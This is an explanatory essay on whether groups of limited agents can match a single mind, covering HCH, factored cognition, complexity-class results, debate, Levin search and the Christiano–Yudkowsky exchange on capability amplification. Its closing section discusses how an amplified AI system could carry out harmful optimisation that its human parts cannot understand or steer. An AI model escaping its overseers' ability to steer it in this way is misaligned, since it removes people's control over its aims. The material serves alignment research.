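# Can many limited agents together match a single mind?

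## What would it mean for many limited agents to match one mind?

When an intellectual task is too large for one person, people divide the work. How far this can go is an old question in economics, computer science and the philosophy of mind. In its sharpest form, the question is whether enough agents, suitably organised, could match a single mind that has all the relevant information and unlimited time, even if each agent can think for only a few minutes, remember only a page of notes, or follow only simple ideas. The question became practical in AI safety in the mid-2010s, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building capable and trustworthy AI systems out of many short pieces of human-like reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the pieces would combine into such systems.

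### Three limits, four senses of "match"

An agent can be limited in its time, its memory or its ability to understand, and the remedies differ. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that tested Christiano's ideas, starts from a worker who has 15 minutes for a task. A group can get around this time limit if each worker leaves notes that the next can read with time left to work. No such worker could hold a list of a million items in memory, so the group also needs a way to handle material that no member sees whole.

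If an agent is limited in what it can understand, extra time and paper may not help at all. In *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gives the example of a four-year-old asked about political economy. Even if the child could consult unlimited copies of itself, its final answer would probably be no better than its first reaction. An adult who had to answer within seconds would also do badly, so a tight enough time limit can look like a limit on understanding.

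"Match" is just as loose a word. A group might match a single mind in any of these senses:

- It gives equally good answers.
- It gives them at comparable cost, counting all the thinking its members do.
- It understands as much.
- It is one subject of thought, as a person is, and not just many subjects who cooperate.

*are corporations superintelligent*, a short explainer, gives the example of a firm that can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. Judged by its answers, the firm does better than any one engineer. But perhaps no employee can explain both the radio and the battery chemistry, so whether the firm understands its phone depends on whether understanding can be spread across many people. And few people would say that the firm has a train of thought about phones beyond those of its employees.

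A group can also match the quality of a single mind's answer but need much more labour to reach it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares two ways of speeding up a search for a fact on the internet. Someone who thought and acted ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one, so they would use nearly ten times the labour to reach the same answer.

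### Factored cognition

Christiano's proposal depends on factored cognition, which means solving a thinking task by splitting it into small, self-contained subtasks that separate members carry out. A subtask is self-contained if a member can do it without knowing the larger problem.

In 2016 Christiano illustrated the idea with a question-answering system, A, that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to A asks it three simpler questions. The first is how to quantify solubility, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The other two are how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, and A answers 360 grams for salt and two kilograms for sugar. The person compares the two figures and reports that sugar is about six times more soluble.

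Christiano calls this amplification, which means building a more capable system by running a weaker one many times. The person and the calls to A together form a new system, A⁺, which answers a question that A could not. A⁺ can then take A's place, and the process can repeat.

The improvement came from the person, who saw that the two figures A already had settled the question. This is also about as easy a case as one could pick, since anyone who remembers school chemistry can see how to split the question, each reply fits on a line, and one division gives the answer. The general hypothesis is much stronger, because it requires that every question of interest can be split into manageable pieces. Members with the same limits must also be able to find the split themselves, because a plan of subtasks that only an expert could have drawn up is little use to a group without the expert.

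The simplest arrangements differ a good deal in power. Write H for Ought's 15-minute worker and x for the task. A single call, H(x), solves only what one worker can solve in 15 minutes. A chain of three calls looks like this:

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Read from the inside out, the expression describes three workers in sequence. The first starts from nothing, knowing that two calls remain, and writes a partial answer. The second improves it, and the third gives the final answer. A branching arrangement is more flexible, since each worker may put sub-questions to further workers, who may do the same. For "What is 351 × 5019?", a worker might ask one colleague for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, and then add the results. The debate centres on this branching arrangement with no limit on the number of calls.

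### Weak and strong HCH

That object is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The acronym contains itself, which was Yudkowsky's suggestion. Christiano defined it in January 2016 through an imagined person called Hugh. With a time limit added, the definition goes:

1. Hugh receives a question and has, say, an hour to answer it.
2. During the hour Hugh may put other questions to a machine, which replies instantly.
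3. The machine's reply to any question is exactly what Hugh would have answered to that question, given an hour and the same machine.

The Hugh behind each reply can also consult the machine, so the definition describes an infinite tree of copies. Copies far enough down receive questions easy enough to answer without help, and their answers are passed back up. In weak HCH, copies exchange only questions and answers. A copy doesn't know the purpose of a question unless the asker included it in the question. Its train of thought is lost once it replies.

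Strong HCH relaxes this. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu (2018) explains that the copies can also message one another directly, and can read from and write to a shared external memory. A copy can return to the same copy with a follow-up question. Copies can also pass pointers, which are short labels that stand for another copy or for a document too long to include. A copy summarising a book can then read the first few sentences and pass on a pointer to the rest. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that the format of the answers affects what each version can compute. According to Zhu, most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, whereas Christiano came to mean the strong one.

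The time limit is surprisingly hard to enforce because real people do not reply instantly. If the clock stops while a worker waits for a reply, the worker gains extra time to think. Ought prefers to have a new worker take over from the written notes after every sub-question. This handoff, the passing of partial work from one member to the next, loses anything the earlier worker had thought of but not written down.

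Christiano wanted a precise target for an AI system to aim at. If some function J returned the right answer to every question, a machine could query J for what it should do and then do it. Nobody can define "the right answer", so Christiano used a person's considered judgement instead. The person receives a question Q and spends a few days on it, using all the usual tools, such as reasoning, programming, experiments and conversation. The person can also consult an oracle, which returns the person's considered judgement about any further question.

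This sounds circular, but it has an exact form. Let R(Q, J) be the answer the person would give to Q after those few days, with J as the oracle. Then J counts as the person's considered judgement if

J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q.

More reflection with J's help would not change any of J's answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J can give randomised answers.

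Chess shows how strong the definition can be. Asked whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's possible moves and asks the oracle whether White wins from the position after each. If any of them wins for White, the answer is yes. The person can judge checkmates directly, and correctness then spreads backwards from them to every earlier position, as long as the person makes sure the chain of questions cannot loop. The person can then play perfectly and needs to know little more than the rules. The group gives ideal answers, but this takes an enormous amount of work, and its members don't understand why the winning move wins.

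Satisfying the equation does not guarantee good answers. Christiano describes an imaginary "virus", an answer that causes anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they were working on. A J that always returned the virus would satisfy the equation. Christiano thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, because a person can answer some questions without help. But he took seriously the milder possibility that bad answers could spread through a network of related questions.

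This approach is attractive for AI because every piece is short enough to observe. Nobody can record a person thinking for a thousand years, but it is feasible to record a person working on one question for a few days and have a learning system try to predict the result. In Christiano's sketch, a predictor serves as J. It answers 99% of questions by predicting what the person would say. For the other 1%, the person does the work, consulting the predictor along the way, and the answer is added to the predictor's training data. If its predictions were perfect, the predictor would satisfy the equation.

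The first version drew its practice questions at random. Almost all random strings are gibberish, so a predictor could score very well on them and still fail every meaningful question. Christiano fixed this by having the predictor practise on the kinds of sub-question that come up when answering other questions. By 2016 Christiano was calling HCH the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", while admitting that it had plenty of problems. A version built on a real predictor could not be more capable than that predictor, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable.

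### "A human thinking for a long time"

People often explain HCH as a way of finding out what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. Zhu's FAQ, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of the agenda, says almost exactly this. The argument is that one copy makes partial progress and passes it to another, who makes a little more. A tree of copies can therefore emulate one person thinking for a very long time, then a team of such people, then a team of teams, and eventually something with the mental output of a large economy. The later steps look fine if the first one holds. But the first step assumes that partial progress isn't lost when one copy passes it to another, and the definition of HCH doesn't guarantee this.

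An online discussion in 2021 made this explicit. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had proposed experiments in which non-experts train an AI model that knows more than they do. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compared the problem to a business owner drafting a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but the pair usually does worse than an owner who is also an expert in law. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well, and that Christiano's methods offered hope of getting that effect efficiently. Wentworth objected that those methods add people but don't give any one person more time. Shah agreed but suggested that a team of 2^100 copies of the owner might still draft as good a contract as the expert.

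Wentworth saw no reason to believe that HCH gives the benefits of long thought, and asked where the idea had come from. Cotra answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. There are hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, each with dozens of features that matter, such as safety, walkability and price. Cotra would examine them one by one if there were plenty of time. An army of clones could divide the work, with each clone checking one feature of one neighbourhood, others combining those reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and a knockout tournament choosing the winner. Wentworth said the idea therefore assumes that problems factor. Cotra agreed, adding that within a larger safety scheme the problem that has to factor is judging how good an AI's proposed action is.

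Cotra's example works because the buyer can list the features in advance and score them separately. Real house-hunters often find out what they want by looking at houses. A buyer might realize at the tenth viewing that morning light matters, and then have to revise the first nine scores. HCH allows for this, since the copy at the top can ask a second round of questions after reading the first answers. But it can do so only if it has enough of its short time left and the answers mention the light.

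Christiano confirmed that the comparison with long thought was the intended hope, and added, "We don't know if all will go well." Christiano was also unsure what "a human thinking 10,000 years" even means, and HCH was partly an attempt to define the phrase. The researcher Adam Shimi traced the claim back to Christiano's early texts. Shah argued more modestly that the comparison need not be literally true, because the safety argument needs only that a large team of non-expert copies could be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found that version clearer, and complained that the usual phrase suggests a structural similarity that doesn't exist. Wentworth described HCH as closer to an infinite bureaucracy, in which nobody thinks for long, however large the total amount of thinking grows.

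By the end, the two sides disagreed less about what HCH is than about what to expect from it. The definition specifies only thinkers who each work for a short time and the channels between them. The hypothesis is that their combined output equals that of one thinker working for a long time. Work on testing this had begun well before the exchange, and in 2018 Zhu reported that Ought was gathering data on how people break tasks down. The exchange also didn't settle whether the group should match an expert or one continuous mind with unlimited time. Matching an expert is the more modest goal, and a group could do that and still fall far short of a mind with unlimited time.

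### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*: a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster; a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together; and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. A person with ten thousand years to think is, in effect, a speed superintelligence, and HCH is an attempt to get the same results from a collective one. A fast enough single mind could easily match a collective by playing every member in turn. Bostrom suspected that a loosely integrated collective, unless it first made itself smarter, would fail on some problems that a quality superintelligence could solve. In a passage quoted in Pollock's reading notes, also titled *Superintelligence*,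 Bostrom describes these problems as having many interlocking parts and no independently checkable steps, and suggests that some art, strategy and science may be of this kind. The guess in *are corporations superintelligent* is that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

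## Is it enough that any computation can be split into trivial steps?

An argument from the theory of computation suggests that ten thousand average physicists, or even ten thousand clerks, could have invented general relativity. It goes back to 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing analysed the work of a "computer", which then meant a person who calculated for a living.

Turing broke calculation down into operations too simple to divide further. At any moment, the few squares of paper the person calculating is looking at and their state of mind determine what they do next. They may change one symbol or shift their gaze to a nearby square, and may also enter a new state of mind. Turing counted recognising a symbol as a single step only if the person could do it at a glance. A reader can recognise a theorem by its number this way if the number is below a thousand or so. To recognise Theorem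 157767733443477, the reader would have to compare two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil.

Even the person's state of mind can be replaced by a written note. The person can stop at any point, forget the whole job and resume later, as long as they leave a note of how to continue. If they do only one step per sitting, the paper and the note together hold everything needed to go on, so a stranger could do the next step just as well.

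The argument for "yes" follows quickly:

1. Whatever a mind does when it thinks is a computation.
2. Any computation divides into steps of Turing's kind.
3. A clerk with almost no memory and no insight can carry out one such step.
4. So enough clerks, sharing enough paper, can do whatever the mind does.

Turing's analysis supports the second and third premises better than the first. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a website on Turing's life and work, Turing argued that the machines could do anything a human being does when carrying out "a definite method". It is far from obvious that Einstein was following one in 1915. The usual reply is that a brain is a physical system and a machine could in principle simulate it, so the definite method is whatever rule the neurons follow. Even if that is right, the argument is still weak on where the clerks get the method.

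In Turing's picture, one clerk can hand a computation to another without losing anything, because the method fixes in advance what the note has to contain. A researcher handing over an unfinished theory has no such method, so the notes may leave out something the next researcher needs.

### One cell at one moment

The clerks share paper, but the copies in weak HCH exchange only questions and answers. The copies can do without paper if each question is about one square at one moment.

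A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a marker on the cell where it is working, and a fixed table of rules. A very simple one adds 1 to a binary number. The marker starts on the last digit. If the marked digit is 1, the machine writes 0 and moves the marker one cell to the left. If the marked digit is 0, the machine writes 1 and stops. Starting from 011, which is binary for 3, the tape develops like this, with an asterisk for the marker:

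| After step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1* |
| 1 | 0 | 1* | 0 |
| 2 | 0* | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 100, or 4. Suppose a member of weak HCH receives the question "What is in cell 1 after step 3?" The member asks three copies what was in cells 0, 1 and 2 after step 2. They reply "blank", "0, marked" and "0". The member looks up the rule for a marked 0 and answers "1". The copy asked about cell 1 had itself asked three copies what was in the same cells after step 1. It was told "blank", "0" and "1, marked", worked out that the marker had moved left to cell 1, and answered "0, marked". Copies asked about step 0 read the answer off the starting tape, which every question includes.

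This works for any Turing machine. The marker moves at most one cell per step, so the content of cell *i* at step *t* depends only on cells *i* − 1, *i* and *i* + 1 at step *t* − 1. After the start, no member sees the whole tape, and none needs to know what the machine is for.

The questions also stay short however long the computation runs. The number of the trillionth step has only thirteen digits. A 100-digit step number fits on two lines, and no physical machine could run long enough to reach that step.

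The number of copies grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each question leads to three more, so a question about step *t* needs 3^*t* copies in the bottom row of the tree. That is 27 copies for the small sum above, and about 5 × 10^47 for a computation that a single clerk with a pencil would finish in 100 steps.

Nearly all of those copies repeat each other's work. The tree for 100 steps contains only 10,201 different questions: one about step 100, three about step 99, five about step 98 and so on, down to 201 about step 0. If members could post their answers on a shared board, about ten thousand of them would be enough. In this example, then, nearly all the copies are needed because members can't share memory, rather than because the work is divided.

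Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a version of this for language models in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. Their "recursive model" can call itself on a sub-question. Each call starts with an empty page and returns only its answer, so this is weak HCH with a language model in Hugh's place. Their construction uses separate questions for the machine's state, the marker's position and the content of a cell, and it needs up to about 4^*t* calls. Each page must hold the original input plus an amount that grows with the logarithm of *t*. For a run of 10^30 steps, the step number takes about 100 binary digits. Yang and colleagues also point out that storing the answers outside the model removes most of the repetition. But division doesn't help with an input too long for a member to read.

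### How far the trees reach

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the question. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any such power. Each class listed below contains the ones listed before it.

| Class | What it contains | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
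| P | Problems solvable in polynomial time | One member alone |
| NP | Problems where a member can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | One member who is shown a solution |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long that takes | Trees of polynomial depth |
| EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH with no limit on depth |
| R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program is sure to settle | Strong HCH |

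Much of the right-hand column comes from two posts that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, published in 2020. Hubinger models the human member as someone who can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder. An arrangement reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has a strategy that leads a perfectly trained system to the right answer.

A game with a limited number of moves illustrates why trees of polynomial depth reach PSPACE. Each level of the tree stands for one move, so the tree is only as deep as the game is long, though it may have a huge number of branches. A single worker could explore it one branch at a time and remember only the current line of play, so these trees can't go beyond PSPACE either.

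Hubinger's earlier post had also proved only that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In that proof, each copy received the entire tape, carried out one step and sent the new tape to the next copy, so the tape had to be short enough to fit into a question. In the follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, copies ask about single cells, numbered from the marker's position. The tape can then be exponentially long, because no copy has to write it out.

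Yang and colleagues also proved that no system of this type can solve problems outside EXP, whatever controller someone designs around the models. This is because there are only exponentially many short questions, so an ordinary machine could fill in a table of all their answers in exponential time.

The same paper also studies chains, in which a worker keeps replacing a page of notes with a summary of that page, or hands the summary to a successor. Yang and colleagues show that such a chain can solve the problems in PSPACE if the page grows polynomially, and that no other way of managing a single page does better. A deep tree can solve the problems in EXP with pages of the same size. They describe the gap between PSPACE and EXP as "widely believed to be strict", and if it is, the tree can solve some problems that the chain can't, however long the chain runs. This is a rather surprising point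 in favour of groups, since one might have expected an endless chain of careful workers to do anything a tree can.

Strong HCH can solve problems beyond EXP because its members can pass pointers. To simulate a Turing machine, a copy receives the symbol under the marker, one pointer to the tape on its left and another to the tape on its right. The copy changes that symbol and passes on new pointers. The message stays short however long the tape grows, so the group can run any program that eventually halts.

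Some problems in EXP are provably not in P, so weak HCH can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone in polynomial time.

### Debate before a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this way of rating safety proposals. It proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge decides who won. The judge works in polynomial time.

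One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge has no time to count them, but Alice must also state how many lie below 500,000, which implies a figure for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob points to one that is. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no winning reply.

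A debate follows only one path through a tree of arguments that may be exponentially large, but that path is informative because the opponent wants to win. The judge can settle problems in P with no statements from the debaters, and problems in NP with one, because a debater can supply the solution to be checked. If the number of rounds grows polynomially and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of queries the judge must make grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, that logarithm is about 20.

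In debate, though, only the judge is a limited agent. The theorem sets no limit on what Alice and Bob can compute, and it requires them to find the best move at every turn. So debate lets a weak judge get reliable answers from strong agents, which is useful for AI safety but doesn't show that weak agents can together match a strong one. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and don't expect practical learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

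### What the theorems assume about the members

The members in these proofs have polynomial time, so they get longer to answer longer questions, whereas Ought's worker gets 15 minutes for any question. A fixed limit matters little for handling the step numbers, since a thousand-digit number fits on a page. It matters much more for reading the input. If the starting tape is a scan of somebody's brain, no member will be able to read it in 15 minutes.

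The scheme also assumes that the copies never make mistakes. If each copy in the 100-step example had a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake, the bottom row alone would contain about 5 × 10^41 wrong answers. Some of these would not affect the answers further up, but the scheme has no way to catch the others.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives an idea of how fast errors accumulate in real models. They trained a small model to reproduce the search records of an exact solver for Go on a 4 × 4 board, and tested it on searches about ten times as long as those in training. The recursive version got the complete record right for 38.5% of positions, compared with 1.0% for a version that wrote everything in one long sequence. Splitting the work helped a great deal. But the test searches averaged 316 calls, so even a model that got 99.7% of its calls right would be expected to get only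 about 38.5% of the records right. With ten times as many calls, the same accuracy per call would produce almost no perfect records. The test was also lenient, because the model always saw the correct context and never had to build on its own mistakes.

Deeper trees can do worse than shallow ones. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that decide how to split a task and pass the parts to copies of themselves. One of the models tested, Qwen3-Coder, often made syntax errors in its code. Letting the copies make further copies created more chances for such errors, and average performance fell.

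### Who writes the procedure?

The most important assumption in these proofs is that the group doesn't have to discover the method itself. Hubinger's definition requires only that a winning strategy *exists* for each problem. In the proof by Yang and colleagues, the machine's table of rules is built into the model from the start. The clerks also need someone to give them the method.

Needing a method first is no problem for the adding machine, since its rules are three lines long and well known. For general relativity, the method would be a procedure that leads from what physicists knew in 1905 to the field equations of 1915. Anyone who could write it down would already have done the hard part, or would have a complete description of Einstein's brain. A group working from such a description would match Einstein, but only because it was running a copy of his mind.

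One experiment gives some evidence of how much the procedure contributes. Yang and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The training examples followed a standard textbook method of assuming something about one variable, seeing what follows, and backing up if there is a contradiction. The small model scored 98% on easy puzzles and 95% on medium ones. Qwen3-235B, nearly 80 times larger but given only an ordinary prompt, scored 88% and 65%. On hard puzzles, which the training had left out, the small model scored 64% and the large one 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since only the small model had practised, but it suggests that a weak agent with a good method can beat a much stronger one without it. However, the small model learned the method from training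 examples, and people had devised it.

*Recursive Language Models* reports that when models choose how to divide a task, they often recover from a bad first split, but the first split still affects how well they do overall. Both the splits and the results improved greatly when people supplied part of the procedure by adding a few examples of good splits to the instructions.

### Searching without insight

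A defender of the clerks could reply that they can search for the procedure themselves. This is possible in principle, and the instructions fit on a page. The computer scientist Leonid Levin, who helped found the theory of NP, described the method in the early 1970s.

Levin search applies whenever an answer is hard to find but quick to check, as with a proof or the factors of a large number. The method is to run every possible program at once, giving shorter programs more time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reviews how it works. A program that is *l* bits long gets a fraction 2^−*l* of the total running time, and whenever a program outputs something, the searcher checks it. The search stops at the first answer that passes. If some program *p* of length *l* would have solved the problem in time *T*, including the check, the search takes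 at most

2^*l* × *T*.

Nobody needs to know *p* or how to solve the problem. For a fixed *p*, the factor 2^*l* is the same for every question, so in theory the search is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor.

The problem is the size of the constant factor. If a 10-bit program takes an hour to run, the search can take up to 1,024 hours, or about six weeks. If a 30-bit program takes an hour, the search can take more than 100,000 years. For a 1,000-bit program, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, the factor is about 10^301.

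Weak HCH can run this search naturally. The member at the top asks one copy whether any program beginning with 0 yields an answer that passes the check within some number of steps, and asks a second copy the same about programs beginning with 1. Each copy adds one more bit and asks again. After 1,000 levels the tree has covered every 1,000-bit program, and the copies can run each one by asking about cells of its tape. Because HCH is imaginary and its copies use no real resources, the factor of 10^301 doesn't prevent the search. A real group could finish sooner by working in parallel but would have to do the same total work.

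Hutter reduced the multiplying factor to 5. The method searches through all mathematical proofs for one showing that some program solves the problem within a certain time, and it runs the fastest program found so far. But the exponential growth remains in a fixed amount of upfront work, which doubles with each extra bit of proof length. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous". The method also requires an exact specification of the problem, and Hutter says it does not help with poorly specified ones. Many questions people would like to ask HCH, such as whether a policy is wise, are poorly specified.

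General relativity lies in between. Checking that a formula reproduces the known orbit of Mercury is easy, but countless useless formulas would pass that test. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) describes a standard remedy, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, of preferring explanations with short descriptions. The task then becomes a search for a short, fast program that reproduces the data, and Levin search applies again, with its usual slowdown.

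Levin does not think the search has to take so long. Human brains evolved for life in the trees, but people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Levin concludes that people must have a built-in method of guessing that is efficient and fairly universal. The search time depends on how concisely the searcher's "language" expresses useful ideas, because every wasted bit doubles the time. People broadly agree about which ideas are neat and which are clumsy, and Levin takes this as a sign that the human "language" wastes few bits, though he admits this is only a feeling.

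If Levin is right, groups of people are in a far better position than groups of clerks. An idea that takes 1,000 bits to spell out for a bare machine might take 30 for somebody with the right concepts, and a large organisation could make the billion or so attempts needed to find it. But most of the group's power then comes from its members. If the same idea takes 40 more bits to express in the concepts of weaker members, a group of them would need about a trillion times as many attempts. The number of attempts grows exponentially with how far the idea lies from anything the members find natural. Real research is easier than this, because a partial success often shows where to look next, whereas Levin search makes no use of near misses.

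Turing's argument establishes that a group can give answers as good as those of a single mind on any task for which somebody supplies the procedure. Universal search extends this to tasks where the members can check an answer, given unlimited resources. Matching a single mind with comparable resources is much harder. It requires a known procedure and shared paper, because without the paper a job of 100 steps can take 10^47 workers.

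The argument has no bearing on whether the group understands anything or is one subject of thought, because it would work just as well if every clerk were an electrical switch. Yudkowsky starts from this fact when he complains that such a group runs a program it does not understand. So does the philosopher John Searle in his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language.

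## Can a group reach ideas that none of its members can grasp?

A clerk can carry out one step of a computation without knowing what it is for. New ideas seem different, because they usually come from somebody who understands them. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a group can reach new ideas without such a person, and Christiano himself supplied one of the hardest cases.

### A relativity textbook by people who live for a day

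In 2016 Christiano imagined a group that has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, the theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Each member exists for one day, and none has ever encountered calculus, which the theory requires. Physics students usually need several years to progress from school algebra to general relativity. There may be no way to teach a member the theory in a day, so the time limit may also restrict what each member can understand.

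The natural ways of organising the work all need at least one member who understands the theory. A planner who outlines the book and an editor who checks the chapters would both have to know what the book is about. If nobody can understand the theory, many members must each hold a fragment of it, and together they still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano said this sounded hard. He thought that ideas slightly too complicated for any one member were the most interesting obstacle to study in experiments with people, and that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly don't address this obstacle.

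Members can do some of the work without understanding it. Someone who has never heard of calculus can differentiate 4x³ + 5x² by following a rule: in each term, multiply the number in front by the power, then lower the power by one. The result is 12x² + 10x. Another member can check the result with the same rule, and neither has to know that it measures how steeply a curve rises. Much of a relativity textbook consists of derivations, which members could do the same way if somebody had already chosen the definitions and rules.

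The explanations are harder. An ordinary author tests an explanation on a student. The group can do this with chapter 1, since a new member can read it and report what was confusing. But a reader of chapter 12 needs the eleven chapters before it, and no member lives long enough to absorb them. Members who don't know what curved spacetime is would therefore have to judge the sentences about it.

Christiano suggested studying a closely related task, in which people must quickly evaluate an expert's argument. He suspected that this only looks easier than solving a problem from scratch, because a group that can evaluate arguments will find it much easier to create them.

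Zhu's FAQ discusses a similar case, in which people who don't know calculus must build a rocket. Zhu thought this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, whose members can build up knowledge in their shared memory. The people would then be workers in a larger thinking system, much like ants in a colony. Zhu admitted being confused about how this would work in detail.

### What no arrangement can recover

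A group might fail at the textbook because nobody has found the right way to organise its members, or because there isn't one. Christiano introduced the idea of an obstruction to separate these cases. An obstruction is a division of all the agents that people could build efficiently into a weaker set L and a stronger set H, where no way of amplifying an agent in L produces anything as good as an agent in H.

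He also defined the opposite, reachability. An agent C is reachable from A if amplifying A gives something at least as good as C, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C. If C is unreachable from A, there is an obstruction between them. Researchers can therefore both design better groups and look for proofs that no design will work.

Christiano described one limit that is easy to prove. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule *f*, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits. The only way to learn the value for a string is to read the string to the person at one digit per second and then ask. If each person has only *N* seconds, the group can find the value for any string of up to *N* digits, but not for any longer string.

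Let *N* be 2, so that each member hears at most two digits. Members can report the value of *f* for "10", "01" and every other string of up to two digits. Someone with three seconds to listen could also report the value for "101". Because *f* is random, its values for the short strings give no information about its value for the longer one, and even a million members can do no better than toss a coin. A second round of amplification doesn't help, because everyone in the larger group has the same two-digit limit.

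By contrast, the same limit on time does not stop a group from working out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, because the answer for the whole string follows from the answers for its parts. If one member reports that "10" contains an odd number of 1s and another reports the same for "1", a third can work out that "101" contains an even number.

Christiano thinks that how much an obstruction matters depends on what *f* contains. If *f* is just random digits, any other random digits would work as well. If it contains details of what somebody values, the loss may be tolerable, because a system can know that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control without knowing much else about them. The worst case is that *f* contains a useful skill, such as making accurate predictions, because a group without that skill may lose out to a competitor that has it.

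Some real skills resemble *f*. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, suggested translation as an example. A bilingual person has learned from many sentences how English corresponds to French, but may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. If the group cuts up a sentence so that no member sees all of it, nobody can use the skill. A member who receives only the word "bank" can't tell whether the French should be *banque* or *rive*.

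In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that the system will lose some abilities as tasks are split, and proposes to go on splitting them anyway. Translations will get worse, and after enough rounds of splitting the system may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. The members will have become "impoverished", able to answer only the billion or so most common questions. Christiano hopes they can make up the loss by learning from outside sources, including human experts, and keeping what they learn in a form the whole system can use.

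Wei Dai was not reassured. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* points out that breaking down a task is itself a skill that people can't fully explain. It involves working out what a request means and what the person making it would object to. People with a shallow knowledge of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so group members with similarly limited knowledge would take requests too literally without realising it. Perhaps experts could train them to detect ambiguity in tiny mechanical steps, but then they would be "human transistors", and Wei Dai asked why one shouldn't just program a computer.

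Christiano replied that the program might work but be exponentially slow. Training an AI to imitate the group's results could then make it fast enough to use. People who see only small inputs can also do far more than hand-written code can. He agreed that a group with only a small core of abilities would not reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped it would get better at this as it grew. On his view, then, the group can lose almost any particular skill as long as its members keep the abilities they need to learn new ones together.

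### Yudkowsky's dilemma

Yudkowsky set out his doubts in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Christiano had asked him to name something that a group of limited agents could not do. Yudkowsky imagined intelligent agents who live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how a group of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation.

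Hessian-free optimisation is a technique for training neural networks, which means adjusting a large set of numbers to reduce the network's errors. Simple methods use only the slope, meaning how the error changes as each number changes. A method can take better steps if it also uses the curvature, meaning how the slope itself changes. The full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million numbers. Hessian-free optimisation uses the curvature without writing out the table.

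Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it has no simple everyday equivalent. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. Even if there were one, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

He could see only two outcomes. Either the group would fail, or it would succeed because its members were carrying out the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understood, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

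The second outcome is a success if only the quality of the answers matters, but somebody has to find the program, and universal search would take far too long. Yudkowsky's main objection was about safety. Building AI from pieces of human thought was attractive because the people's good intentions might carry over to the whole system. But if none of them understands Hessian-free optimisation, none can tell whether the system is using it for good or evil, so they can't steer it.

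Christiano replied that he had never claimed a system must have good aims because its parts do. He thought bad aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a strong search for whatever scores well by some measure. The plan was to start with weak agents that don't optimise in these ways, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He granted that well-meaning members could carry out a harmful optimisation by accident, and that the plan fails if the group can't be made more capable without it.

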